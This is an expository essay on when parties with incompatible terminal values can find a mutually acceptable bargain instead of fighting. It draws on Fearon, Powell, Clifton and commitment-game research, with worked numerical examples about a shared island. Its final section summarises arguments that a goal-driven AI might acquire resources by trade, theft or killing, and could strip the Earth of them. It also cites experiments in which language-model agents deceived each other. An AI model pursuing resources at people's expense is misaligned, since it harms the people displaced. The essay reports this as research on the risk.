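# Conflicts with no mutually acceptable bargain under incompatible terminal values

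## When a bargain exists and when it does not

A terminal value is something a party wants for its own sake. Two parties' terminal values are incompatible when no state of the world can fully satisfy both. Suppose two communities share an island. One wants it left wild because its members hold that wild land is good in itself. The other wants it covered with temples because its members believe they owe that worship to their god. Each hectare of temples means one less hectare of wild land, and no discovery about ecology or construction will reconcile the two aims. If the first community wanted wild land only to keep its drinking water clean, a good filter might do instead.

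The two sides still need not fight. The wild-land community may hate the thought of temples on half the island but hate war more, because war would kill its members and might end with temples on the whole island. Economists and political scientists therefore treat this as a bargaining problem and ask whether any settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting.

A party's reservation value is the least it will accept, and it depends on what the party expects to get if the talks fail. Negotiation scholars call a party's fallback its BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The zone of agreement, or bargaining range, is the set of settlements that every party prefers to no agreement. According to Sebenius, in *BATNAs in negotiation*, the appeal of each side's fallback determines whether a zone exists and where it lies. The distance between the two sides' ideals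 is therefore not enough to determine whether there is a zone. Sides with opposite ideals can have a wide one if both fallbacks are dreadful, while sides that differ only slightly can have none if both fallbacks are excellent.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own standard and none worse off. Every settlement in the zone is a Pareto improvement on having no agreement. Because each community judges a settlement by its own standard, neither has to accept the other's view of what the island is for.

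### Fearon's model

The standard model of this comparison comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars recur even though they are costly. He showed that, under fairly broad conditions, there is an agreement that two rational states would both prefer to war. Many scholars at the time thought wars were easily explained by deadlock, in which no such agreement exists.

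Let the stake have size 1. Side A gets a share x of it and side B gets the rest, 1 − x. For now, each side values a share at its size. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability p, and fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, whoever wins.

A's average result from fighting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which is p − cA, so A will accept any share x of at least p − cA. B's average result from fighting is 1 − p − cB, so B will accept a settlement if 1 − x is at least that much, which means any x up to p + cB. The zone of agreement therefore runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is cA + cB, the combined costs of fighting, so the odds of victory affect where the zone lies but not how wide it is.

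If p = 0.6 and both costs are 0.1, fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so the bargaining zone runs from 0.5 to 0.7.

| A's share | A's gain over fighting | B's gain over fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The two gains add up to 0.2 in every row, which is the total the sides would lose by fighting. Moving down the table, A gains exactly what B loses, so the contest among peaceful settlements is constant-sum, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same total (people often say "zero-sum"). Both sides can still gain from a settlement because the payoffs from any division add up to 1, while those from a fight add up to 0.8. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War* likewise describe the division of territory as zero-sum, then derive a range of deals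 that both sides prefer to war, provided war causes some loss.

In Fearon's version with money, two people can split $100 if they agree on how. Otherwise, each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The strength of the parties' feelings affects the zone through the costs. Fearon measures cA and cB relative to the value of winning, so a side that sees little to gain from victory has high costs in the model even if it would suffer little damage. A side with intense terminal values has low costs even if it would suffer heavy damage. If both communities came to care ten times as much about the island while the damage from a war stayed the same, each cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and the zone would shrink to the strip between 0.59 and 0.61. Greater intensity alone never closes the zone,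 though a narrow zone is easier to miss. Fearon suspects that secrets and bluffing do more harm when the zone is small.

The zone is often wider than in the simple version, because many parties value the first part of a stake more than the last. The first hundred hectares of wilderness, for example, may save most of the species. Suppose each side values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the stake gives half the satisfaction of the whole. A, whose prospects in war are still worth 0.5, now accepts a share of 0.25. B's prospects are worth 0.3, so B accepts 0.09 of the stake, which leaves up to 0.91 for A. Even if fighting itself did neither side any harm, both would accept any share for A from 0.36 to 0.84, because each prefers a sure share to a gamble that gives the same share on average. Fearon's proof covers every case of this kind. It relies on the fact that a party with steady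 or diminishing returns gets at least as much satisfaction from a sure share p as from a chance p of everything. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature since Fearon's proof, use the same fact to show that giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning always works in the basic model.

### What the result assumes

Fearon states some of the conditions behind this result and builds others into the payoffs. Five of them matter for conflicts over terminal values.

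1. Fighting costs both sides something. With no costs and steady returns, the zone shrinks to the single point x = p. The costs must also fall on whoever makes the decision, and Fearon sets aside the case of leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens pay for it, though he thinks it very important in practice. Nor does the result hold for a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

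2. The sides can divide the stake or draw lots for it. If the island must go whole to one community, the only possible shares are 0 and 1, and neither lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon also requires that neither side prefer a gamble on everything to a sure share of the same average size. On both points Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that a peaceful draw with the same odds as the war would still suit both sides better than the war.

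3. The parties agree on the odds. Let A put its own chance of victory at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.65. A holds out for at least 0.5 and B for at least 0.55, and the stake is too small for both. In general the zone loses as much width as the two estimates exceed 1 when added together.

4. The parties care about outcomes and not about the act of agreeing. Suppose that signing any treaty with temple-builders feels to A like a betrayal, and that the feeling is as bad as losing 0.25 of the island. A then needs a share of 0.75 to make up for it, and B will not go above 0.7.

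5. Neither side wants the other's loss for its own sake. If B's suffering pleases A, the damage that war does to B is no longer pure waste in A's eyes, and it may make up for A's own costs.

Each proposed barrier to any settlement undermines one or more of these conditions. An indivisible stake cannot be split. Spite turns the other side's losses into a benefit, and a value that counts compromise as a loss makes the agreement itself harmful to whoever holds that value. Competition alone for the same scarce thing is a weaker candidate than it looks, because all five conditions can still hold when the two communities want every hectare for opposite uses.

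### Better than fighting, or better than leaving each other alone

People who say that two parties have "nothing to offer each other" may mean that no possible deal would be better than fighting, or that no possible deal would be better than peacefully going separate ways, with each side keeping what it has.

In ordinary commerce, the only alternative to a bargain is to walk away peacefully. A buyer and a seller do this when no price is acceptable to both, and no harm results. Models of war instead compare a bargain with war. According to Baliga and Sjöström, disagreement in these models means war, which is distinct from keeping the existing division of the stake, and that division may or may not survive.

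The same island can have many mutually acceptable deals when the baseline is fighting and none when the baseline is going separate ways. If A holds 0.4 of the land, with p still 0.6 and both costs still 0.1, it expects 0.5 from fighting. A therefore prefers war to the status quo, which makes it what Powell calls "dissatisfied". B holds 0.6 and expects 0.3 from fighting, so it prefers the status quo. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both sides, but it would leave B worse off than the present division, because B would have to give up land.

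In the bargaining model, a settlement is "mutually acceptable" if it leaves each side better off than war would. It need not be fair or just, because the zone of acceptable settlements reflects what each side could take by force. Baliga and Sjöström mention that Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. This left Carthage better off than another war would have, but clearly worse off than if Rome had left it alone.

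Suppose instead that A already holds 0.6 of the land. Both sides do better under this division than they would by fighting, so neither wants to fight. They also cannot find a new division that both prefer, because any land A gains B loses. Their disagreement can therefore continue indefinitely without a fight. An empty bargaining zone leads to a fight only when at least one side prefers fighting to the existing division.

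The basic model assumes that peace costs nothing, but Powell points out that states pay for the forces that deter an attack. They may prefer to fight if paying for deterrence forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. Suppose that a lasting armed peace would cost each community 0.15. A then needs a share of at least 0.65 to prefer peace to war, while B will concede no more than 0.55, so the bargaining zone disappears. An enforceable treaty under which both sides disarmed would restore it.

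### Empty zones and missed ones

Parties often fight even though a zone of agreement exists. Fearon traced wars between rational states to two causes, and in both, the states fail to reach or keep a deal that each prefers to war.

One cause is private information together with a motive to lie about it. Let p be 0.6 and A's cost 0.1, as before. B's cost is 0.3 with a probability of 60 percent and 0.1 with a probability of 40 percent, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, which B can accept or reject. If A demands 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise fights. Demanding 0.9 gives A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74, which is more than 0.7. A therefore demands 0.9, and war follows 40 percent of the time, even though both sides would have preferred a settlement at 0.6 to war, whatever B's cost.

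B cannot solve this by telling A the truth. B would gain by claiming low costs even if its costs were high, so A has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon proves that if announcements are costless and A does not pick its demand at random, A will demand the same share whatever B announces. His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even because Japan had better intelligence and an army that outsiders underrated. Japan could not convince Russia of its strength by asserting it, and revealing its war plans would have spoiled them.

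Uncertainty about how deeply the other side holds its values is, in principle, less of an obstacle to a bargain than uncertainty about its military strength. Baliga and Sjöström report that when the parties are unsure only of each other's preferences, such as how much they mind the losses from fighting, a division in proportion to military strength satisfies every possible type of opponent, so an impartial mediator could propose it. When the parties are unsure of each other's strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

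The other cause is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some settlement to war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to. The MIT slides give a two-round example in which a war in the first round settles both rounds. Suppose A has a 0.3 chance of winning now and will have a 0.9 chance in the next round, and war costs each side 0.1. If B fights at once, it expects 0.7 in each round less the cost, or 1.3 in total, and A expects 0.5. If A kept to a share of 0.3 in both rounds, B would get 1.4 and A would get 0.6, so both prefer that deal to war. But once A is strong, it can demand the entire stake, because B would do no better by fighting. The most A can credibly offer B is therefore everything in the first round and nothing in the second. That is worth 1 to B, less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting at once, so B attacks in the first round.

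In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell states the general rule that bargaining is sure to fail when one side's gain in power from one round to the next is larger than the surplus. The surplus is the amount by which the whole stake exceeds what the two sides could secure by force.

An advantage in striking first has a similar effect. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked by surprise, and with probability 0.4 if B did. A will forgo a surprise attack only if its share is more than 0.7, and B will do so only if A's share is less than 0.5. No division meets both conditions, so at least one side always has a reason to attack. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to the war that would actually occur, because only one of them can strike first.

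When two sides miss a bargain that both would have accepted, it can look to outsiders as if no such bargain existed. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to the Soviet Union, and a damaging war followed. Fearon's explanation is that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, since each concession would have made the next demand harder to resist. He offers this as a possible contribution to the war and does not claim to have settled its cause. To an outsider, the same refusal could suggest that the Finns regarded their soil as beyond bargaining.

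Inspectors, mediators and guarantors can help when the parties have missed a mutually acceptable bargain. They can't help when no such bargain exists, because the parties already understand each other perfectly and would keep any bargain worth making. A bargain then becomes possible only if the payoffs change, through a change in what the parties lose by fighting, the ways of dividing the stake, or the values themselves. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that if no acceptable middle ground exists, war is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one side without being worse for the other. They place that case outside their survey, as most of the formal literature does.

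Fearon's model cannot be used to determine how often a mutually acceptable bargain exists. His proof shows what follows from his assumptions, and his historical cases are only illustrations. Long civil wars are particularly hard to explain by private information. Powell cites figures showing that a quarter of civil wars last at least a decade and a tenth last over twenty-five years, but the fighters usually know their enemy's strength and resolve quite well after the first few years. He infers that commitment problems are the more promising explanation, though he calls this a research "bet". The bet seems reasonable, but a long war between enemies who know each other well is also what one would expect if no bargain had ever been acceptable to both sides. The length of the war does not show which explanation is correct.

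## Indivisible stakes, appetite for risk and absolute priorities

An indivisible stake is a disputed thing that keeps its value only if one side holds all of it. If the island is indivisible, no possible division falls within the bargaining range. A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, while either would get nothing by giving way. Fearon accepts that war could be rational in such a case, though he thinks it requires small costs and some bad luck. If B's cost rose from 0.1 to more than 0.4, B would expect a net loss from fighting and would rather let A have the whole island. Indivisibility therefore rules out a bargain only when each side's chance of victory is larger than its cost of fighting.

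Fearon gives two possible examples of an indivisible stake: abortion in domestic politics and the choice of a prince for the Spanish throne. He finds neither wholly convincing, mainly because the sides can usually pay each other. Suppose A takes the whole island and pays B for it. B will accept any payment worth at least 0.3 of the island, and A can afford up to 0.5, so a payment in that range lets them divide the island's value. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

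The sides can also link the dispute to another one, so that whoever loses the first wins the second. They can also take turns or draw lots. Fearon cites a study of the Sicilian Mafia, whose bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among the families.

Fearon admits that such devices often fail in practice. A dispute over who should be king of Spain set off the Franco-Prussian War, and in principle the two candidates could have alternated, one ruling for three years and then the other for one. Fearon assumes that nobody thought to propose this, and it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home. He concludes that when a stake is effectively indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the stake itself.

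His reasons are weaker when each party has only one terminal value. Money helps the temple-builders if they can use it to build temples elsewhere, but not if their god wants temples on this particular island. Taking turns fails too, because once one side has cleared the forest, it won't be there for the other side's turn. If the wild-land community also cares about other forests, or about its children's schooling, the temple-builders have something to offer it.

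### Appetite for risk

Fearon's proof also doesn't cover parties that prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share. Suppose each side values a share x at x squared, so that half the island is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. Economists call such parties risk-seeking, but they need not enjoy gambling. The wild-land community might care about a wolf population that needs most of the island to survive, and the temple-builders might want a circuit of shrines that is worth little until it is nearly complete.

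With even odds and a cost of 0.1 to each side, fighting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1, or 0.4, to each side. A sure share x is worth at least that much only if x squared is at least 0.4, so each side needs a share of about 0.63. Those shares add up to about 1.26, so no division satisfies both sides. An equal split would be worth 0.25 to each, and they would prefer it to war only if fighting cost each of them more than 0.25.

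Fearon doubts that many leaders have had preferences like these. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting bets that will, on average, lose him his state and his regime, and he names Hitler as a possible exception. He assumes that leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have. That assumption is reasonable for heads of state, but it gives no reason to doubt that someone could care about a wolf population.

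### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Powell replies to both problems by treating war as a lottery that destroys part of the prize. Suppose the territory cannot be divided. A wins it with probability p, B with probability 1 − p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

Now suppose the two sides agree to a costless lottery, a random draw that gives each side the same chance of winning as fighting would, without the losses from fighting. The lottery is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is more than war is worth to either side whenever d is greater than zero. If p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, while the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B.

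Powell extends the argument to any process of offers, threats and fighting, however complicated, provided that both sides know how it works. If A wins the stake with probability pA, and the process destroys an average fraction dA of the value in the cases where A wins, then the process is worth pA(1 − dA) to A. A random draw that gives A the same chance is worth pA. The same holds for B. Powell compares this to two firms in a contract dispute. If an arbitrator would give each of them about the same chance of winning as a court, both should prefer arbitration, because it costs less than a lawsuit.

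The risk-seeking sides also prefer the draw, because a fair draw is worth 0.5 to each of them and war is worth 0.4. Their dislike of partial shares makes no difference, because both war and the draw leave one side with everything and the other with nothing. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out, in private correspondence, that the argument extends to risk-seeking states. If a war could also end in a partial victory, the draw would need to include that outcome with the same probability.

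The odds of the lottery need not match the odds of the war exactly. With p at 0.6 and both costs at 0.1, A prefers a lottery to war if it gives A more than a 0.5 chance of the island, and B prefers one if it gives A less than a 0.7 chance. This range has the same end points as the old bargaining range, but is measured in chances instead of hectares. For the two risk-seeking sides, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

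Clifton takes a different view in a footnote to *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), or AI systems that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Clifton claims that if rational agents fight over an indivisible issue, the conflict is not inefficient for them. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's definition of an inefficient conflict as one where all the agents would have preferred a different outcome. If A wins the island in a war that harms both sides, both would have preferred A to get it without the war. Clifton's appendix seems closer to Powell's view, since it lists "indivisibility and inability to randomize" among the causes of inefficient outcomes.

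### Why the loser might fight anyway

In Powell's simple model, war eliminates the loser, so nobody is left to contest the result. After a draw, however, the loser still has its army. Suppose A's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.6 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.1. If A loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result and expects 0.5 from fighting. If B loses, it expects 0.3 from fighting. Either loser would therefore fight, and since both sides can see this in advance, the draw can't resolve the dispute.

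The prospect of a destructive war can't solve this problem on its own. A side that lost the draw would accept the result only if the harm it expected from fighting outweighed its chance of winning the island. But a side that expected that much harm would have given up the island without a draw. So whenever indivisibility blocks a settlement, both sides would be tempted to fight after losing a draw, and they need another way to hold the loser to the result.

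One such means is a deposit that each side could hand to a trusted third party before the draw and would forfeit if it fought after losing. A's deposit would have to be worth more than 0.5 of the island to A, and B's more than 0.3 to B. Firms in arbitration can rely on courts to enforce the award, but states usually have no comparable third party to hold the deposit.

For this reason, Powell classes indivisibility and risk-seeking as commitment problems, which reduces Fearon's three explanations for war between rational states to two. The reclassification affects the remedy, because if the only obstacle is the loser's temptation to renege, the two sides need only a strong enough guarantor. Powell's argument shows that a better outcome than war exists, but not that the parties could reach it. A few days before the Second World War, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he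 saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Britain could hardly have expected him to accept the result if they had drawn lots for eastern Europe and he had lost.

Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, agree that a weighted coin flip would in principle settle a dispute over an indivisible stake, but that states could not trust each other to honor it. They found a similar problem in disputes over divisible stakes. A weak side may fight a war it expects to lose because it values what it holds while the war lasts. Their main example is the Sri Lankan civil war, which began in 1983. The Tamil Tigers, a separatist movement, held territory with its own courts and bank for more than two decades before the government defeated them.

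An example with invented figures shows how their model works. Suppose that A would hold 0.2 of the island during a long war and B would hold 0.8, and that A would then win everything with probability 0.9. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 for as long as it lasts. A is patient and puts 90 percent of the weight on the period after the war, while B is impatient and puts only 20 percent on it. War is therefore worth 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.1) + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, to A and 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.1) + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.58, to B. The two values add up to 1.4, so no permanent division will satisfy both.

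Both sides would still gain from a peaceful agreement that imitated the war. A would hold 0.2 of the island and B 0.8 for as long as the war would have lasted, and then A would hold 0.9 and B 0.1. This plan is worth 0.83 to A and 0.66 to B. But at the handover, B could either accept 0.1 of the island or start a war worth 0.58 to it. A expects B to start the war, so it rejects the plan.

### Binding agreements between AI systems

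Clifton suggests that AGIs might be much better than people at making promises they can't break. Each could let the other inspect a copy of it to verify what it had committed to do. They could also jointly build a successor system whose goal was to carry out their treaty. If two AGIs drew lots for a stake that they couldn't share, the successor could give it to the winner even if the loser no longer accepted the result.

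Game theorists have worked out how much such commitments could achieve. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) discusses a game in which two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so without commitments both fight. No single pair of moves gives both players more than 2, but a fair draw to decide who gives way gives each an average of 5.

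Kalai and colleagues prove that players can reach this result through voluntary commitments, each of which depends on what the other player commits to. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, a fallback move and the lottery it wants. If they name the same lottery, the device adds their two numbers, drops the whole-number part and uses the remaining fraction to decide who wins. If they name different lotteries, each makes its fallback move, which in this game is to fight. A player who picks its number at random makes the fraction random too, so the other player cannot bias the draw. Under the theorem, players in any two-player game with finitely many moves can reach any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least what it could secure on its own.

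The players have to share one random draw. In earlier work on "program equilibrium", Tennenholtz had each player submit a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. If two such programs randomize separately, they will sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. In a close variant of the game above, Kalai and colleagues calculate that separate randomizing gives each player at most 3⅛, compared with 5 from a joint draw.

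Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the early program-equilibrium constructions as brittle because they require the two programs to match exactly, and cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read each other's code both cooperated and deceived. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Revealing code to a rival may also expose a system's weaknesses.

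Clifton gives several reasons why even advanced systems might fail to bind themselves. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and a system that stops to do so may fall behind its rivals. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could design a successor or examine an opponent's inner workings. The most complex systems might never be able to prove to each other that they had disclosed everything relevant. Greater powers of commitment could also do harm, because they would let an agent bind itself to carry out threats as well as to keep treaties.

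Language models already use binding agreements when someone else enforces them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted to defect. In single rounds with no special arrangements, the models defected throughout. The study then tested four remedies: repeated play, reputations, contracts and mediators. Under a contract, the players agreed on payments that depended on each player's actions. A mediator made moves for players who delegated to it, following a plan that all players could read in advance. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among the capable models. Repeated play worked much less well when the models' partners kept changing.

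This is encouraging for Powell's lottery, since a mediator of this kind could also draw lots and make the loser's move on its behalf. However, the games were not contests over an indivisible prize, and the experimenters guaranteed that every contract would hold. The results suggest that models will use a guarantor if they have one, but they are weak evidence about whether rival systems could create one.

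### A draw that both sides can trust

A costless lottery also needs a source of chance that neither side can rig, and language models are a poor source. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw random numbers from 15 distributions, including a coin weighted to land heads 70 percent of the time. When the researchers made 1,000 separate requests for each distribution, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution. The models did slightly better when they produced all 1,000 in one response, but the median model passed only 7 percent of the tests.

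*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models can describe a probability distribution accurately and still fail to sample from it. Agents playing games can likewise work out how often they should choose each move but be unable to randomize in those proportions. A model can easily call a random-number program instead, but its opponent would have no reason to trust a program that the model controls.

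Public sources of randomness offer a better solution. In June 2025 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a free service run with the University of Colorado Boulder. The service measures pairs of entangled photons and turns the results, which are individually unpredictable even in principle, into strings of 512 random bits. In its first 40 days it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. The physics paper behind it, *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024), describes a chain of digital fingerprints that lets outsiders check how the researchers extracted each string. Two parties could agree today to read a string from next month as a fraction between 0 and 1, and to give A the island if the fraction is below 0.6.

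Without a trusted outside source, two parties can flip a coin by exchanging messages, but not perfectly fairly. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, 2021) restates a 1986 result by Cleve that in any such procedure with r rounds of messages, a cheating party can shift the odds by on the order of 1/r, for example by quitting when the messages start to go against it. The result assumes that the honest party must still settle on heads or tails if the other quits. With a hundred rounds, the best procedures reduce the bias to around one percentage point. This would not matter to the two risk-seeking sides, since each prefers any lottery between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. A fairer coin would not prevent the more serious danger, which is that a party quits the procedure in order to fight.

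### When one value outranks every other

Now suppose each community gives its aim for the island absolute priority, so that this aim outweighs any amount of anything else it values. Philosophers also call this lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Such a community ranks its options by the chance of getting the island, and considers lives and money only when two options offer the same chance.

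Both sides still prefer Powell's lottery to war if they agree on the odds. A war and a draw that each give A a 0.6 chance of winning are equal on the value that comes first, and the draw is better on everything else. But A would reject a draw that gave it a 0.599 chance, however many of its members the war would kill. Only the lottery that exactly matches the odds of war is therefore acceptable to both sides. Side payments can't widen the range, because no sum of money could make up for even a tiny loss in the chance of winning.

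With ordinary preferences, two sides can disagree somewhat about the odds and still both prefer a lottery to war, because fighting is costly. Absolute priorities remove that leeway. Suppose A puts its probability of winning a war at 0.55 and B puts its own at 0.50, so their estimates add up to 1.05. The table shows which lotteries each side would accept. The figures are calculated from the basic model, not taken from Fearon or Powell. "Ordinary" means that the side's cost of fighting is 0.1, as before.

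| Preferences | Lowest chance A accepts | Highest chance for A that B accepts | Lotteries acceptable to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| A absolute, B ordinary | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| A ordinary, B absolute | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| Both absolute | 0.55 | 0.50 | None |

When both sides have absolute priorities, no lottery is acceptable to both, however many lives and however much money they would lose in a war. In this example, both would accept some lottery if only one side had absolute priorities, because the other side's losses from war would outweigh the disagreement about the odds. The deadlock also requires overconfidence. If A put its chance of winning at 0.45 instead of 0.55, both sides would accept any lottery that gave A a chance between 0.45 and 0.50.

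A community that puts the island first still cares about damage to the island itself, so a war that causes such damage can leave room for a bargain. Suppose both sides have absolute priorities and expect war to destroy a fifth of what each values in the island. War is then worth 0.55 × 0.8, or 0.44, to A, and 0.50 × 0.8, or 0.40, to B. Both would accept any lottery that gave A a chance between 0.44 and 0.60 of getting the island. Absolute priorities therefore eliminate the bargaining range only if the war leaves the stake largely intact and does most of its harm to things the parties rank lower.

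Perhaps few people have truly absolute priorities. Someone who did would sacrifice any amount of health, wealth and family life to raise the chance of success by one in a billion. But a very strong ordinary preference can also prevent a bargain. If both communities cared ten times as much about the island, so that each cost fell to 0.01, the costs would offset a disagreement of at most 0.02, less than the 0.05 in the example.

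How much this matters depends on whether the parties can agree on the odds. Powell assumes that they do, since neither side in his model has private information. Fearon cites John Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Robert Aumann further concluded that two such agents cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that they cannot know both that they are rational and that their estimates differ. Fearon thinks real leaders can disagree for other reasons. They may believe their own side's rhetoric about the courage of its soldiers, or their analysts may reach different conclusions about a war too complicated for anyone to predict well.

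Commitments could help with the part of the problem that comes from private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies agents that can make both their promises and their disclosures depend on what the other side promises and discloses. It proves that such agents can reach every efficient outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as it could make itself alone. Clifton gives the example of a party that could prove its military strength only by exposing a secret technology. It agrees to show everything if the other side first binds itself not to exploit the secret, and the two then hold a lottery instead of fighting, with odds based on the evidence.

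Such an exchange would not remove disagreements that arise because the forecast is difficult. Clifton notes that very complex civilizations in conflict might be able to learn how willing the other side is to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of what it would do. Two AI systems with the same data but different simulations could easily arrive at estimates that add up to 1.05. If they had ordinary preferences and conflict reduced each side's payoff by 0.1, they could still settle on a lottery. If both gave the stake absolute priority, they would have to improve their forecasts until the estimates added up to no more than 1.

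## Goals that compete for the same matter

The temple-builders and the wild-land community disagree about what the island should look like. Parties with no opinion about each other's aims can also come into conflict because they need the same materials. Suppose a third community arrives that cares only about computing the digits of pi. It has nothing against temples or wolves, but its computers need electricity, and the island is the best place for its solar panels.

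### Why different goals lead to the same resources

Much of the thinking about this kind of competition comes from AI research. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) argued that almost every goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). His example is a robot that cares only about playing chess. More computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire computers, including other people's. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds that if others own the resources, such a system might trade for them, but it might also steal or kill to get them.

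The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea "instrumental convergence". It means that a few intermediate goals, such as gathering resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the argument into mathematical form. Its model universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources, while others yield resources that the agent can spend anywhere. At the end, the agent scores the state of each region and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

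A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces something extra, as a solar panel eventually generates more energy than it took to make. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan includes harvesting that region. They extend the proof to an agent that cares about the region a little. Suppose its best score elsewhere is 100 without the region's resources and 130 with them. It will harvest the region if spoiling it could lose the agent at most 20 points, but the proof no longer applies if the loss could be 40.

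They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of digits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the digit, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the rows it cares about. Suppose it cares about a single row, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to a second row of four digits. Using only its own row, it has to burn two digits to flip the other two, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns the second row instead, it ends with four. An agent that also cared about the second row would turn nearly all of that row's digits into 1s or burn them, so anyone who lived there and wanted a different pattern would lose whether or not the agent cared about the row.

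Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI system would strip the Earth of resources unless doing so would use more resources than it yielded. Each square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. They were replying to writers who had argued that such a system would leave people alone because space contains far more energy than the Earth does. Others had argued that the system would prefer to trade, but in the model the agent trades only while trade brings in more than it could get by force. The same comparison sets a party's reservation value in Fearon's model of war.

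The model has only one planning agent and treats everyone else as part of the environment, so it can't show what two planning agents would do to each other. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that the claim may have little predictive value because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. Even if predictions about power-seeking fail, two unrelated goals can be incompatible because the same matter can't serve both.

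### Linear and satiable goals

How easily two parties can settle such a conflict depends on how each values additional resources. A goal is linear in resources if every further unit of matter or energy is worth as much as the last. The pi community's goal is linear if each digit takes the same amount of energy and is worth the same to the community. A goal is satiable if a limited quantity of resources can fulfill it, as when a community wants exactly one temple and needs only one site.

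Two satiable parties may have nothing to fight about. If each needs 0.3 of the island, there is enough for both. A bargain is also easy when only one party is satiable. Suppose A's utility is linear in its share of the island, and A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of it. B wants only 0.05 of the island. War is worth 0.63 to A and gives B a 0.3 chance of getting what it wants. If A instead lets B have 0.05, A keeps 0.95 and B is fully satisfied.

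A satiable goal can still lead to large demands. A community that wants only one temple may also want the rest of the island to defend it, since every extra watchtower makes the temple a little safer.

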